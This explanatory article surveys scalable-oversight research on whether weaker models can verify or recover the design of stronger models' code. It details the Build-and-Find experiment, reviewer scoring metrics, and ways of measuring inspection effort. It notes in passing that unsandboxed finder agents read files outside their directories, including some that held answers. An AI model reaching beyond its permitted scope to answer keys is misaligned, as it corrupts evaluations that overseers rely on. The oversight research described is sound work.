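# Can weaker AI models recover or verify the answers of stronger ones, and how is the inspection effort measured?

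## What does it mean for a weaker model to check a stronger one?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a less able overseer can supervise a more able AI system. The overseer may be a person or another model, and in many experiments a weaker language model judges the output of a stronger one. Researchers often use computer code for these tests, because running the code usually shows whether the overseer judged it correctly.

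*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A coding agent (a model that edits and runs code on its own) was asked to make the `isnull` filter in Django, a Python framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false. Its patch looks finished, with a change to the right part of the code, a guard that admits only values in the pair (True, False), and a new test. But the project's official test still fails because Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the guard admits 1.

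When a patch leaves out required behaviour, a reviewer who sees only the patch has to notice what is missing. Guo and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, nine real patches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with this flaw, and it accepted all nine. Nine cases are few, but GPT-4.1, a more capable commercial model, also struggled, catching only 27% of such omissions when it saw only the patch.

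### Why weak models stand in for people

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed over time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training AI well with limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focused more on ability than on scarce attention. They wanted supervision that stays reliable after models surpass people at most of the skills a task needs. Later definitions no longer assume a human overseer, and the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) covers any weak evaluator.

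An experiment in which people supervise a system more capable than they are is hard to score. If nobody can tell whether the system's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it correctly, except where something like a proof checker can decide. Researchers therefore use a weak model in place of the person and a strong model in place of the future system, and they ask questions whose answers they already know.

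Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe their judge models as stand-ins for humans, used to save money and time. Their study took about five million model calls, probably too many to hire people for. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also used weak models to stand in for humans, but for the related problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. According to Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, the difference is that scalable oversight tries to strengthen the overseer, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to get good behaviour from the strong model despite a poor overseer.

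Burns and colleagues also name the main weakness of the analogy, which is that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from people. This objection is serious if a result is meant to predict how well human overseers will do. But a company might well use a small model as its actual code reviewer, because it is cheaper or because the company trusts it more. The objection doesn't apply in that case, because the model isn't standing in for a person. Neither use seems to be far along, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

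People served as overseers before models did. Bowman and colleagues tested a design that Cotra proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the model, without expert help, to do a task they could not do reliably alone. Experts only grade the result at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' simplified version, participants could use the model only by chatting with it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from either MMLU, a collection of exam questions, or QuALITY, which asks about a story of some 5,000 words. They had five minutes to consult the story.

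On MMLU, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people with the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts were 90% on MMLU and 94% on QuALITY, so people with the model still scored well below the experts.

It is less clear that the people were overseeing the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the MMLU transcripts and found that participants did worse on questions where the conversation went beyond one turn. This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. A person and a model working this way can outscore either one alone without the person catching any of the model's errors. When Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions chosen to be outside their knowledge, the assisted participants got 71% right,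 and the model alone got 75%.

### Recovering, verifying and solving

An overseer who receives the Django patch could solve the problem by ignoring the patch and writing a fix from scratch, or verify the patch by deciding whether it works. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as something that takes a problem and a proposed response and returns accept or reject, without an answer key.

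In recovery, which is less familiar, the overseer reads the work to establish what its author decided or intended, such as which values the guard was supposed to let through. *Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026) tests this. A builder agent writes code from a specification, and a finder agent gets the code without the specification and answers multiple-choice questions about the design. One question is how a web framework arranges its middleware, the layers of code that each request passes through. A finder can answer it by locating the code that registers those layers and calls them in order.

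A reviewer can succeed at recovery and fail at verification, or the reverse. Someone who reads the Django patch can understand perfectly that it is meant to allow only booleans and still miss that it fails. If anything, the clear purpose makes the patch more convincing. A failing test, however, shows a reviewer that the patch is wrong even if they have no idea what its author intended.

Verifying and finding can also overlap with solving, which is the main reason the results are hard to interpret. A verifier that can solve the problem may simply compare its own answer with the one it is checking. A finder that knows how web frameworks usually work may pick the right option without opening a file. Interpreting a high score therefore requires knowing how well the inspector could have done without the work, and how much inspecting it did, measured in bytes, tokens, calls or minutes.

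### When checking is easier than solving

Most of the hope for weak overseers rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. Sudoku is the standard example. To check a finished grid, you confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes no insight, whereas filling in the grid can take guesses that you later have to undo. Bonato (2018) uses Sudoku to introduce the class NP, which is roughly the set of problems whose answers are quick to check. Whether all of these problems are also quick to solve is an open question, known as P versus NP.

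By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence of how common such problems are. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

How hard a claim is to check also depends on what its author provides. Checking that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes one multiplication. Checking that 8,051 is the product of two primes, without being given the primes, takes a search for the factors, although whoever made up the number only had to multiply. With numbers of several hundred digits, the first kind of claim stays easy to check, while the second becomes far harder.

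The claim behind the Django patch, that the guard rejects *every* value that is not a boolean, is of the harder kind. One counterexample refutes it, and a reviewer who is told to try the integer 1 will see the problem in seconds. Without that hint, the reviewer has to think of the case and know a fact about Python that even a careful reading of the patch would not reveal.

Some experiments build in this sort of gap on purpose. In several of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the strong model sees an article and the judge does not. The judge can confirm that a quoted passage occurs in the article, but not that the rest of the article supports the same conclusion. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, the gap arose on its own when participants sometimes accepted plausible false statements because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

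People can make mistakes even on an easy check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Mistakes add up over many checks, so someone who makes a mistake in one sudoku check out of a hundred has only about a 76% chance of checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes correctly, if the mistakes are independent.

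### Scoring a reviewer

To score a reviewer, experimenters need a ground-truth label for each piece of work, which they treat as correct. Guo and colleagues got their labels by running each project's official tests, which the reviewer never saw. Zhou and colleagues used problems with known answers. Labels can be wrong if their source is flawed. For example, a patch can pass weak tests without solving the task.

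The reviewer's catch rate, which some papers call the true negative rate, is the share of wrong work that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate, or over-rejection, is the share of correct work that it rejects. Many studies also let the reviewer abstain by answering "uncertain". In those studies, coverage is the share of all cases that the reviewer decides, and risk is its error rate on the cases it decides.

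The counts below are invented. Three reviewers each see the same 100 patches, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches: rejected / accepted / uncertain | Correct patches: rejected / accepted / uncertain | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 / 9 / 9 | 8 / 28 / 4 | 70% | 20% | 87% | 20% |
| Rejects everything | 60 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
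| Very cautious | 12 / 0 / 48 | 0 / 8 / 32 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The ordinary reviewer decides 87 patches and gets 17 of them wrong (9 bad ones accepted, 8 good ones rejected), which gives a risk of about 20%. The denominator of the catch rate includes abstentions, as it does for Guo and colleagues. The reviewer's catch rate is therefore 70%, because it accepted 15% of the bad patches and left another 15% undecided.

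A reviewer that rejects everything catches every error but provides no information about which work is correct, so a catch rate means almost nothing without a false-alarm rate beside it. One remedy is to report balanced accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues do, which is the average of the share of wrong work rejected and the share of correct work accepted. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 50% on this measure, the same as random guessing.

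Risk can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. Rejecting every patch carries a risk of 40% in the table because 40 of the patches are correct. In the main test set of Guo and colleagues, 90 of 122 patches were defective, so rejecting everything would have had a risk of 26% at full coverage. A reviewer's risk on that set would have to be lower than 26% to be much evidence of skill. The very cautious reviewer in the table makes no errors, but it leaves 80 patches for someone else to judge.

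### What counts as weaker

Studies rank models by strength in different ways. Zhou and colleagues have each model attempt each problem under review 64 times and define its strength as the share of attempts that succeed. Burns and colleagues use the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Guo and colleagues call a reviewer weak if it comes from an earlier or smaller product tier than the agent under review, and they state that this is a label, not a measurement. Lin runs each of six models at high and low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, which gives twelve inspectors. It is not obvious in advance whether a top-tier model on low effort is weaker than a mid-tier model on high.

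These orderings can conflict. When Guo and colleagues gave reviewers an organised summary of each patch and its possible gaps, Llama-3.1-8B caught 70% of the defective patches, while Qwen3-235B, with about thirty times as many parameters, caught 28%. But Llama also rejected 75% of the correct patches, compared with 19% for Qwen3. Qwen3 was therefore a little better at telling correct patches from defective ones, though the difference is slight with only 32 correct patches in the set, and neither model was very useful as a reviewer.

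A model that is weaker overall can also be just as good at a particular task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, though they acknowledged that these votes may partly reflect what people like. They then had models write programs to play a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 and the first to reach 21 wins. Models above a certain rating had found the winning strategy, so higher ratings brought no further improvement.

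People recruited as non-experts can also turn out to be no weaker than the model on the questions they are given. In each of the two groups that Bowman and colleagues recruited, one participant scored far above the others without any help (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and beat the model's best result. The researchers left both out of the analysis.

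## How are answer recovery and inspection effort measured?

Build-and-Find, which Lin published in May 2026 and revised that November, measures recovery and inspection effort together. It has six steps:

1. The experimenter writes a specification for a program, including design choices that the code should follow, and multiple-choice questions about what the specification requires.
2. A builder agent receives the specification and writes the program in an empty directory.
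3. A script checks that the program compiles.
4. A finder agent receives a fresh copy of the code and the questions, but not the specification or the builder's instructions.
5. The finder searches and reads the files as it likes and writes down its answers. A script compares them with the answers that follow from the specification.
6. The experimenter repeats the process. In Lin's experiment, every builder did every task twice, and every finder inspected each program three times, with the options reshuffled.

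The two tasks were a small database and a small web framework, both written in Rust. Each task came with 15 four-option multiple-choice questions.

The middleware question shows what a finder has to do. The specification requires every middleware layer to implement the same trait (Rust's term for a shared interface) and the framework to call the layers in the order they were registered, outermost first. The three wrong options describe other ways to build a framework, such as using the existing library Tower. In one program by GPT-5.4-mini, the function `build_middlewares` puts the layers in a list in their configured order. Another function passes the list to code that calls the layers one by one before the request reaches its handler. A finder that reads both functions can rule out the other options.

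Lin used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and MiMo 2.5 Pro and MiMo 2.5 from Xiaomi. Each model ran at both effort settings, and all 12 configurations served as both builders and finders. They produced 48 programs with a median length of about 4,200 lines, of which 41 compiled. Six more compiled when Lin later looked for the project one directory further down, and the remaining one contained no source code.

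Each of the twelve finders inspected each of the 41 programs three times, for a total of 1,476 main runs and 22,140 answers. The finders worked without a sandbox, and in 62 of these runs they reached outside the run's own directory. Excluding those runs changes accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points and doesn't change any builder's rank.

Lin designed the protocol to compare how legible different builders' code is, not to test weak inspectors on strong models' work. The data include GPT-5.4-mini inspecting programs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but also Opus 4.7 inspecting programs by GPT-5.4-mini, and most of the published results average over all the finders. For oversight research, the experiment is probably most useful as a carefully documented way of counting effort.

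### Counting bytes

Lin measures effort in novel inspection bytes. Software on the experimenter's computer counts the text that the finder's tools return, such as file contents and search results, and the text of the finder's search and read commands. Only new text counts, so a file that stays in the conversation is counted once, even if the software sends it to the model again at every step. The count excludes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools, and transmission overhead.

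Inspection effort could also be measured in tokens, the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that providers count to measure and bill the use of their models. But a provider's total usually includes the earlier conversation every time the software re-sends it, so a finder that works in many small steps has a much higher total than one that reads the same files in a few large steps. Providers also divide text into tokens differently, though this matters little for Lin's comparisons because they are always between programs inspected by the same finder. Lin reports token use separately, as a record of the computation involved.

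Counting bytes has drawbacks too. The count leaves out the reasoning a finder does after reading, which could be most of the work if the code is short but subtle. It includes everything the tools return, whether or not the model uses it, so a careless search that returns a huge file counts as a lot of effort. The finder also answers all 15 questions in a single run, so there is no separate count for the hard ones.

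### From bytes to an effort score

Lin looks at recovery and repeatability before effort, because a finder could keep its byte count very low by reading nothing and guessing.

For every builder, finders correctly answered at least 96% of the scored questions on each task where the builder had a program that compiled. The scored questions are those about choices that the program was judged to implement. Finders that saw no code did about as well, which limits what this gate can show. A finder's answers agreed across its three trials 96.9% of the time for the database and 98.2% for the web framework.

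The effort comparison then uses only the runs in which the finder answered every scored question correctly. Lin calls each combination of a finder and a task a cell. For builder $b$, finder $f$ and task $t$, let $c(b,f,t)$ be the average number of novel bytes in the fully correct runs. This is divided by the lowest such average for any builder in the same cell:

$$r(b,f,t) = \frac{c(b,f,t)}{\min_{b'} c(b',f,t)}$$

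The builder's effort score, $R_b$, is the geometric mean of these ratios over the $n_b$ cells in which the builder has at least one fully correct run:

$$R_b = \Big(\prod_{(f,t)} r(b,f,t)\Big)^{1/n_b}$$

A score of 1 means the builder's code took the least reading in every cell. A score of 2 means it typically took twice as much reading as the easiest code in the cell.

Here is an invented example with two builders and two cells.

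| | Builder A | Builder B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in cell 1 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Ratio in cell 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Bytes in cell 2 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Ratio in cell 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| $R_b$ | √(1.00 × 1.11) ≈ 1.05 | √(1.50 × 1.00) ≈ 1.22 |

Using ratios prevents a finder that always reads a lot from dominating the average. But a missing cell can distort the score. If the finder in cell 2 never answered every question correctly from A's code, that cell would drop out of A's average, and A's score would improve from 1.05 to 1.00. Lin therefore reports the number of contributing cells next to each score.

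### Whose code took the least effort to inspect?

Lin scores the high-effort and low-effort agents as separate panels. Each panel has six builders and 12 cells, one for each of six finders on each of two tasks. These are the results for the high-effort panel, with 95% intervals for each task.

| Builder | $R_b$, both tasks | Cells | Database | Web framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.03 | 12 | 1.06 (1.00–1.20) | 1.01 (1.00–1.01) |
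| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.32 | 12 | 1.35 (1.16–1.61) | 1.30 (1.27–1.33) |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.51 | 12 | 1.65 (1.46–1.89) | 1.39 (1.21–1.54) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 12 | 1.57 (1.26–1.94) | 1.59 (1.50–1.72) |
| MiMo 2.5 | 1.64 | 12 | 1.89 (1.63–2.28) | 1.42 (1.33–1.56) |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 1.98 | 6 | 1.98 (1.76–2.23) | none compiled |

GPT-5.5's lead is fairly clear, especially on the web framework, but the intervals for the mid-ranked builders overlap. The intervals also treat the programs as fixed, and each builder produced at most two usable programs per task, so it's hard to know how much the scores would change if the same models wrote new programs.

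MiMo 2.5 Pro's score of 1.98 comes from the database alone, because neither of its web frameworks compiled. Four of the other five builders scored higher on the database than on the web framework. On the database task, MiMo 2.5 Pro scored only slightly below MiMo 2.5.

In the low-effort panel, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini tied at 1.15, although GPT-5.4-mini was missing one cell. The other four builders scored between 1.75 and 1.93. MiMo 2.5 Pro again had only six cells, this time because neither of its databases compiled.

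Finders agreed only moderately about whose code was easier to inspect. Lin measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of builder pairs two finders rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that two finders agree on about three pairs out of four. The average tau was 0.49 for the database and 0.61 for the web framework in the high-effort panel, and 0.44 and 0.55 in the low-effort panel. Legibility therefore depends partly on the reader, so a different set of finders might have ranked the builders differently.

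A low score may also reflect short code rather than clear code, because $R_b$ does not adjust for length. Lin observed that the OpenAI models tended to write more concise programs, with flatter layouts and shorter README files, while the Claude models wrote longer descriptions and more comments. An overseer with little time may still prefer short code, but a low score isn't evidence that the design is easier to find per line of code.

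In both panels, code by the higher-tier model in the OpenAI and Anthropic families took as much reading as code by the lower-tier model, or slightly less. I see no sign in these results that stronger models write code that is harder to inspect, but I would treat this as weak evidence because the differences are small and there are only two tasks.

$R_b$ can't show whether weaker *finders* have to read more, because each ratio compares programs inspected by the same finder, so differences between finders cancel out. Lin's token totals give a rough comparison. At high effort, GPT-5.4-mini used more tokens per run than GPT-5.5 (638,000 against 547,000), but at low effort it used fewer (329,000 against 389,000). It was slightly less accurate at both settings. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a consistent difference in inspection effort.

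### Other units of effort

Studies of inspection count effort in several other units, and each has a different weakness.

| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novel bytes | New text that tools deliver, plus search and read commands | Leaves out reasoning |
| Total tokens | All text processed in every call, including repeats | Grows with the number of steps, even if the inspector reads nothing new |
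| Unique tokens | Each piece of input or output once | Hides the computation spent on re-reading |
| Model calls | How many times the model runs | One call can include several searches and any amount of reasoning |
| Repeated votes | How many separate verdicts are combined | Votes from one model tend to share the same errors |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Changes with prices and discounts |
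| Human minutes | Time that a person spends checking | Depends on the person's speed and knowledge |

The number of model calls is a weak measure of effort because one call can include several tool calls. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), models wrote programs together with proofs of correctness in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Over ten model calls, GPT-5.4 averaged about 21 tool calls because it often ran three searches at once, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made ten because it always made one tool call at a time. These models were writing programs and proofs rather than inspecting answers, but counting model calls has the same problem as a measure of inspection effort.

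A limit on calls is also different from the effort actually spent. When Yao raised the limit from 10 to 50 calls per problem, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 60% to 95%, but the average number of unique tokens only doubled, from 26,000 to 52,000, because the agent stopped as soon as it solved a problem.

Which of two inspectors takes less effort can depend on whether effort is measured in time or money. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that check whether an agent's work meets a list of criteria. The paper's own system, Sauron, took 30 seconds and cost $0.21 per case, while a simpler checker that received the agent's full activity log took 14 seconds and cost $0.26.

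Minutes are the natural unit of effort if the overseer is a person. They can also serve as a limit, like the five minutes that Bowman and colleagues gave participants to consult a story. Converting between minutes of human attention and tokens read by a model requires an assumption about what each is worth.

A single run is weak evidence of inspection effort, whatever the unit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies between repeated attempts at the same problem, and varies more on the problems that use the most tokens.

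### How repeated context changes a total

Token totals are especially hard to compare because a language model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to re-send the conversation each time. Providers store the results of processing the earlier text, which is called caching, and charge less for text that comes from the cache.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) gives a simple formula for the total. If each of $T$ calls adds $m$ new tokens, the model processes

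$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{m\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

input tokens, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Suppose an inspector opens one file of 5,000 tokens per call, and ignore its output. The table shows its input under four conventions.

| Convention | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Each token counts once | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Cached tokens count as a tenth | 72,500 | 195,000 |
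| Cached tokens count as half | 162,500 | 575,000 |
| Every token counts fully in every call | 275,000 | 1,050,000 |

Inspecting twice as many files doubles the effort by the first convention and nearly quadruples it by the last.

Researchers count cached tokens in four ways. Yao counts each token once, which treats cached text as free, but notes that in practice input for a ten-call run would cost about 50% more. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) counts a cached token as a tenth of a new one. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) weights cached, new and output tokens in the ratio 1:2:12, based on list prices for GPT-5.4. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) includes cached text in full at every call in its token totals, but uses the lower cache price in its cost figures. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) excludes text read from the cache.

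In real work, the total depends heavily on which tokens are counted. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineer used 993 million tokens, of which 94.8% were cached text that the model read again. Without the cached text, the total is about 52 million. Adding up only the fields that the provider labels "input" and "output" gives 3.8 million, because the provider lists newly stored text separately.

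Lin's token totals probably consist mostly of repeated text as well. The finder runs, including those on programs that did not compile, averaged about 540,000 tokens, of which only 1.4% were output. A typical program has 4,200 lines, or about 42,000 tokens at a rough guess of ten tokens per line. The average run therefore processed about 13 times as many tokens as a typical program contains.

The best way to count text depends on the purpose of the measurement. Novel bytes count text once, which suits measuring how much evidence an inspector needs to reach an answer. Ignoring cached text would be misleading when measuring how much computation the inspection takes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that the engineer's work used about 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 37 if re-reading cached text took no energy. Their model hasn't been checked against measured energy use for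 conversations this long, so the figures could be well off.

Comparisons can also be distorted by how tokens are counted. Agents sometimes hand part of a task to subagents, which are separate copies of the assistant with their own conversations. In the logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the main record included only each subagent's last call, and so undercounted the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. Lin's totals include subagents. Vendors also count tokens differently, so *Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) counts all the text with one tokenizer. This makes amounts of text comparable, but the counts no longer match the ones vendors bill for.

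### What is lost when failed runs are left out

$R_b$ uses only fully correct runs. About 83% of the main runs on the database and about 90% on the web framework met this condition, so the effort comparison excludes roughly 200 of the 1,476 runs. The finders answer about 99% of the scored questions correctly, but a run usually has 14 or 15 scored questions, and a single mistake excludes it.

Excluding failed runs prevents a finder that glanced at one file and guessed wrong from making the program look easy to inspect. But an average over successes measures only how much reading it took when inspection worked. An overseer planning ahead needs to know how much reading to expect in total, including failed attempts.

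Work on coding agents suggests that counting only successful tasks can greatly understate token use. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of a coding agent. The agent used an average of 259,000 tokens on tasks it solved and 698,000 on tasks it failed. Its success rate ranged from 23% to 39%. At a success rate of 30%, the average over all tasks would be about 566,000 tokens, more than twice the average for solved tasks. Dividing the total tokens by the number of solved tasks would give about 1.9 million per solved task, about seven times the average for solved tasks alone.

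*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that failed attempts to repair bugs needing changes in several places cost more than successful ones, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 depending on the agent. The comparison again depends on which tokens are counted. One agent's failed repairs used 69% fewer new input tokens than its successful ones but more than twice as many cached tokens, so counting only new input would have made the failed repairs appear to take less effort.

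These results don't show that long runs cause failure. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) also found that failing attempts produced more output, but it points out that a harder situation may cause both the failure and the extra effort. Either way, if the hard cases are the ones that fail, an average over only the successful runs is biased toward the easy cases.

This could also make $R_b$ misleading. Suppose a finder inspects A's program three times and is fully correct each time, after reading 50,000 bytes per run. It also inspects B's program three times. It is fully correct in one run, after reading 40,000 bytes, and makes mistakes in the other two, after reading 120,000 bytes in each. B's program gets the better effort score, 1.00 against 1.25, even though the finder read 280,000 bytes in total to get one fully correct run.

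Lin's recovery gate is meant to prevent this, and it probably works reasonably well in this experiment, since most runs were fully correct for both tasks. It would work less well when a weak inspector often fails, which is the case that matters most for oversight. With a recovery rate of 50% per question, almost no run would have all 15 answers right, so there would be hardly any effort measurements to average.

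If every run is included, the measured effort depends partly on the limit the experimenter sets, because an agent that can't solve a problem usually continues until it reaches that limit. Sanayei and colleagues count any criterion that the checker hasn't decided in time as not met, so unfinished checks stay in both the effort and the accuracy figures.

The clearest option is to report both the success rate and the average effort over all runs, at a stated limit. Yao does this, and the results show why it matters for weaker models. On the hardest group of problems, with a limit of 50 calls, GPT-5.4 solved 87% and used an average of 139,000 unique tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4-mini solved 18% and used 207,000. That is about 160,000 tokens per solved problem for GPT-5.4 and 1.2 million for GPT-5.4-mini.

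## What does a high recovery rate show?

In Build-and-Find, finders with access to the code chose the expected answer 96.7% of the time, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. To judge whether the finders recovered nearly all of the builders' design choices, we also need their scores in Lin's two control conditions. In the question-only baseline, they received the questions without the code. In the other condition, they could look up the answers in the specification behind the questions.

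| What the finder receives | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 61 | 97.2% |
| Questions and code | 1,476 | 96.7% |
| Questions and specification | 72 | 99.9% |

The finders did about as well without the code as with it. When Lin matched the runs by finder, task and trial, access to the code changed accuracy by −0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +2.6. The interval is wide for 22,140 answers because they all address the same 30 questions. More answers to one question do little to predict how finders would do on a new one, so the calculation resamples whole questions.

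Inspection may still have been useful, but accuracy on this test can't show whether it was. The specification raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the baseline, so reading the code could hardly have added more than that, and the upper end of the interval is close to 2.7 points. The code may have given the finders nearly everything they lacked, given them nothing, or led them to get a few more answers wrong.

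A finder that reads the code correctly and reports what it does can still get a question wrong, because the expected answer comes from the specification and the builder's code may differ from it.

The baseline depends on which runs are counted. Lin ran the question-only test 72 times and excluded 11 runs that had read files outside their own directory, including three that had opened files containing answers. Surprisingly, the excluded runs averaged only about 80%, so removing them raised the baseline from 94.5% to 97.2%. Against the 94.5% baseline, the code would have seemed to add about two percentage points.

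Finders can do this well without code partly because many of the design choices are ordinary engineering. A model may expect a database to use write-ahead logging (recording each change in a log before applying it) and pick the option that mentions it. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often choose the right answer on popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question.

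### Taking away the answer options

In July 2026, Lin took eight of the ten questions on which finders without the code had been least consistent, asked them again without options, and graded the free-text answers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both at high effort, answered each question three times with the code and three times without it. The multiple-choice figures below are for the same finders, programs and questions.

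| Format | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Free text | 38 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

Removing the options lowered the finders' scores by 21 percentage points when they had the code and by 73 points when they didn't. A drop of about 20 points is not unusual. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models scored 86.9% on a set of news questions with options and about 70% on the same questions without them. The much larger drop without the code suggests that the options had been supplying information the finders would otherwise have had to read in the code.

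The clearest case is the question about how the framework arranges its middleware. The finders described the arrangement correctly in all six attempts with the code and in none of the six without it. The failures are unsurprising because there are several reasonable ways to arrange middleware. When given four options, the finders picked the right one every time, with or without the code.

This is the best evidence in Build-and-Find that inspection helps, but the 96 answers are repeated attempts at only eight questions about two programs. The finders did better with the code on seven of the questions and slightly worse on the eighth. These questions were hard to answer consistently without the code, so the benefit is probably larger than it would be for all 30 questions. Both finders are strong models, and MiMo 2.5, the lower-tier Xiaomi model, wrote both programs, so the check doesn't show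 whether a weak finder could do the same with a stronger model's code.

Lin graded the answers by hand from a sheet that didn't state the condition, but answers cited files only if they were written with the code, so Lin could often tell which condition an answer came from. A language model graded the same 96 answers and agreed with Lin on 82.

In a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion, *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), four models answered 528 free-text questions about ten well-known Python projects. Access to the code, stripped of comments and documentation, raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because a third of the score is for naming specific files and functions, which is difficult without the code.

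Models may also answer questions about well-known projects from memory. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that models did much worse on questions about software projects when the questions were posted after their training data ended, and concluded that memorization explained much of their success on older questions. Build-and-Find avoids this problem by using newly written programs, so the finders' head start there must come from general knowledge or from the questions themselves.

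Free-text answers are harder to grade because someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer is right. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos. The model scored 80.6% with answer options. Without them, it scored 23% when graded by one judge model and 30% when graded by another. When a third procedure matched each free-text answer to the closest option, the score was 73.9%. Much of the apparent drop therefore depends on how strict the grading is.

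Piercy and colleagues suggest a compromise where an agent searches with only the question and sees the options just before it answers. For one of their agents, withholding the options during the search lowered the score by at most about three points on any of six video benchmarks. The same design would suit Build-and-Find, because the finder could no longer use the options to guide its search and a script could still grade the answers. Build-and-Find would still need a question-only baseline, since a finder that learned nothing from its search could still guess from the options.

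### When the program departs from the design

A finder can recover a design choice only from code that implements it. Lin therefore labelled each program-question pair to decide which to score. A pair counted as implemented if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both at high effort, each chose the expected answer in at least two of three runs. Of the 592 scored pairs, 589 qualified under this rule and three through manual review.

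The procedure is partly circular because both models are also finders in the experiment. If they choose the expected answer from general knowledge, it is recorded as the program's design even though it may not be, and other finders then score a point for the same guess. The rule also tends to leave out pairs on which these two models gave a different answer. Accuracy was 98.9% on the scored pairs and 96.7% on all pairs.

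Lin later checked the labels against the source code. A model-assisted search flagged 205 of the 592 pairs, and Lin ruled on each one, usually by approving a model's draft decision. Lin removed the labels from 195 pairs. In 190 of them, the program didn't implement the choice or the code was ambiguous, and in the other five it implemented something different. Yet finders had chosen the expected option in 97.3% of their answers on these 195 pairs, almost as often as on the 397 pairs that kept their labels (99.7%).

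Some of that 97.3% comes from how the pairs were selected, because nearly all of them were included only if the two labelling models had mostly chosen the expected answer. But those models are only two of the 12 finders. Even if both had chosen the expected answer every time, the other ten would have chosen it about 97% of the time.

Most likely, the finders relied on prior knowledge: they expected a well-built database or web framework to have a certain feature and chose that option whether or not the program had it. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the expected option can be the closest match to the code without being quite true. In one question, the expected option includes a limit on memory allocation that almost no program met, but a careful reader might still have chosen it as the best of the four. Two other questions usually have a second correct option. These three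 questions account for 59 of the 195 pairs.

The programs that matter most for oversight are those that depart from their specification. A finder that relies on its expectations will be right about conventional programs and wrong about the exceptions, but its accuracy will still be high if exceptions are rare. Lin proposes that future versions of the test vary the specification among equally plausible designs, so that the expected answer isn't always the most common one.

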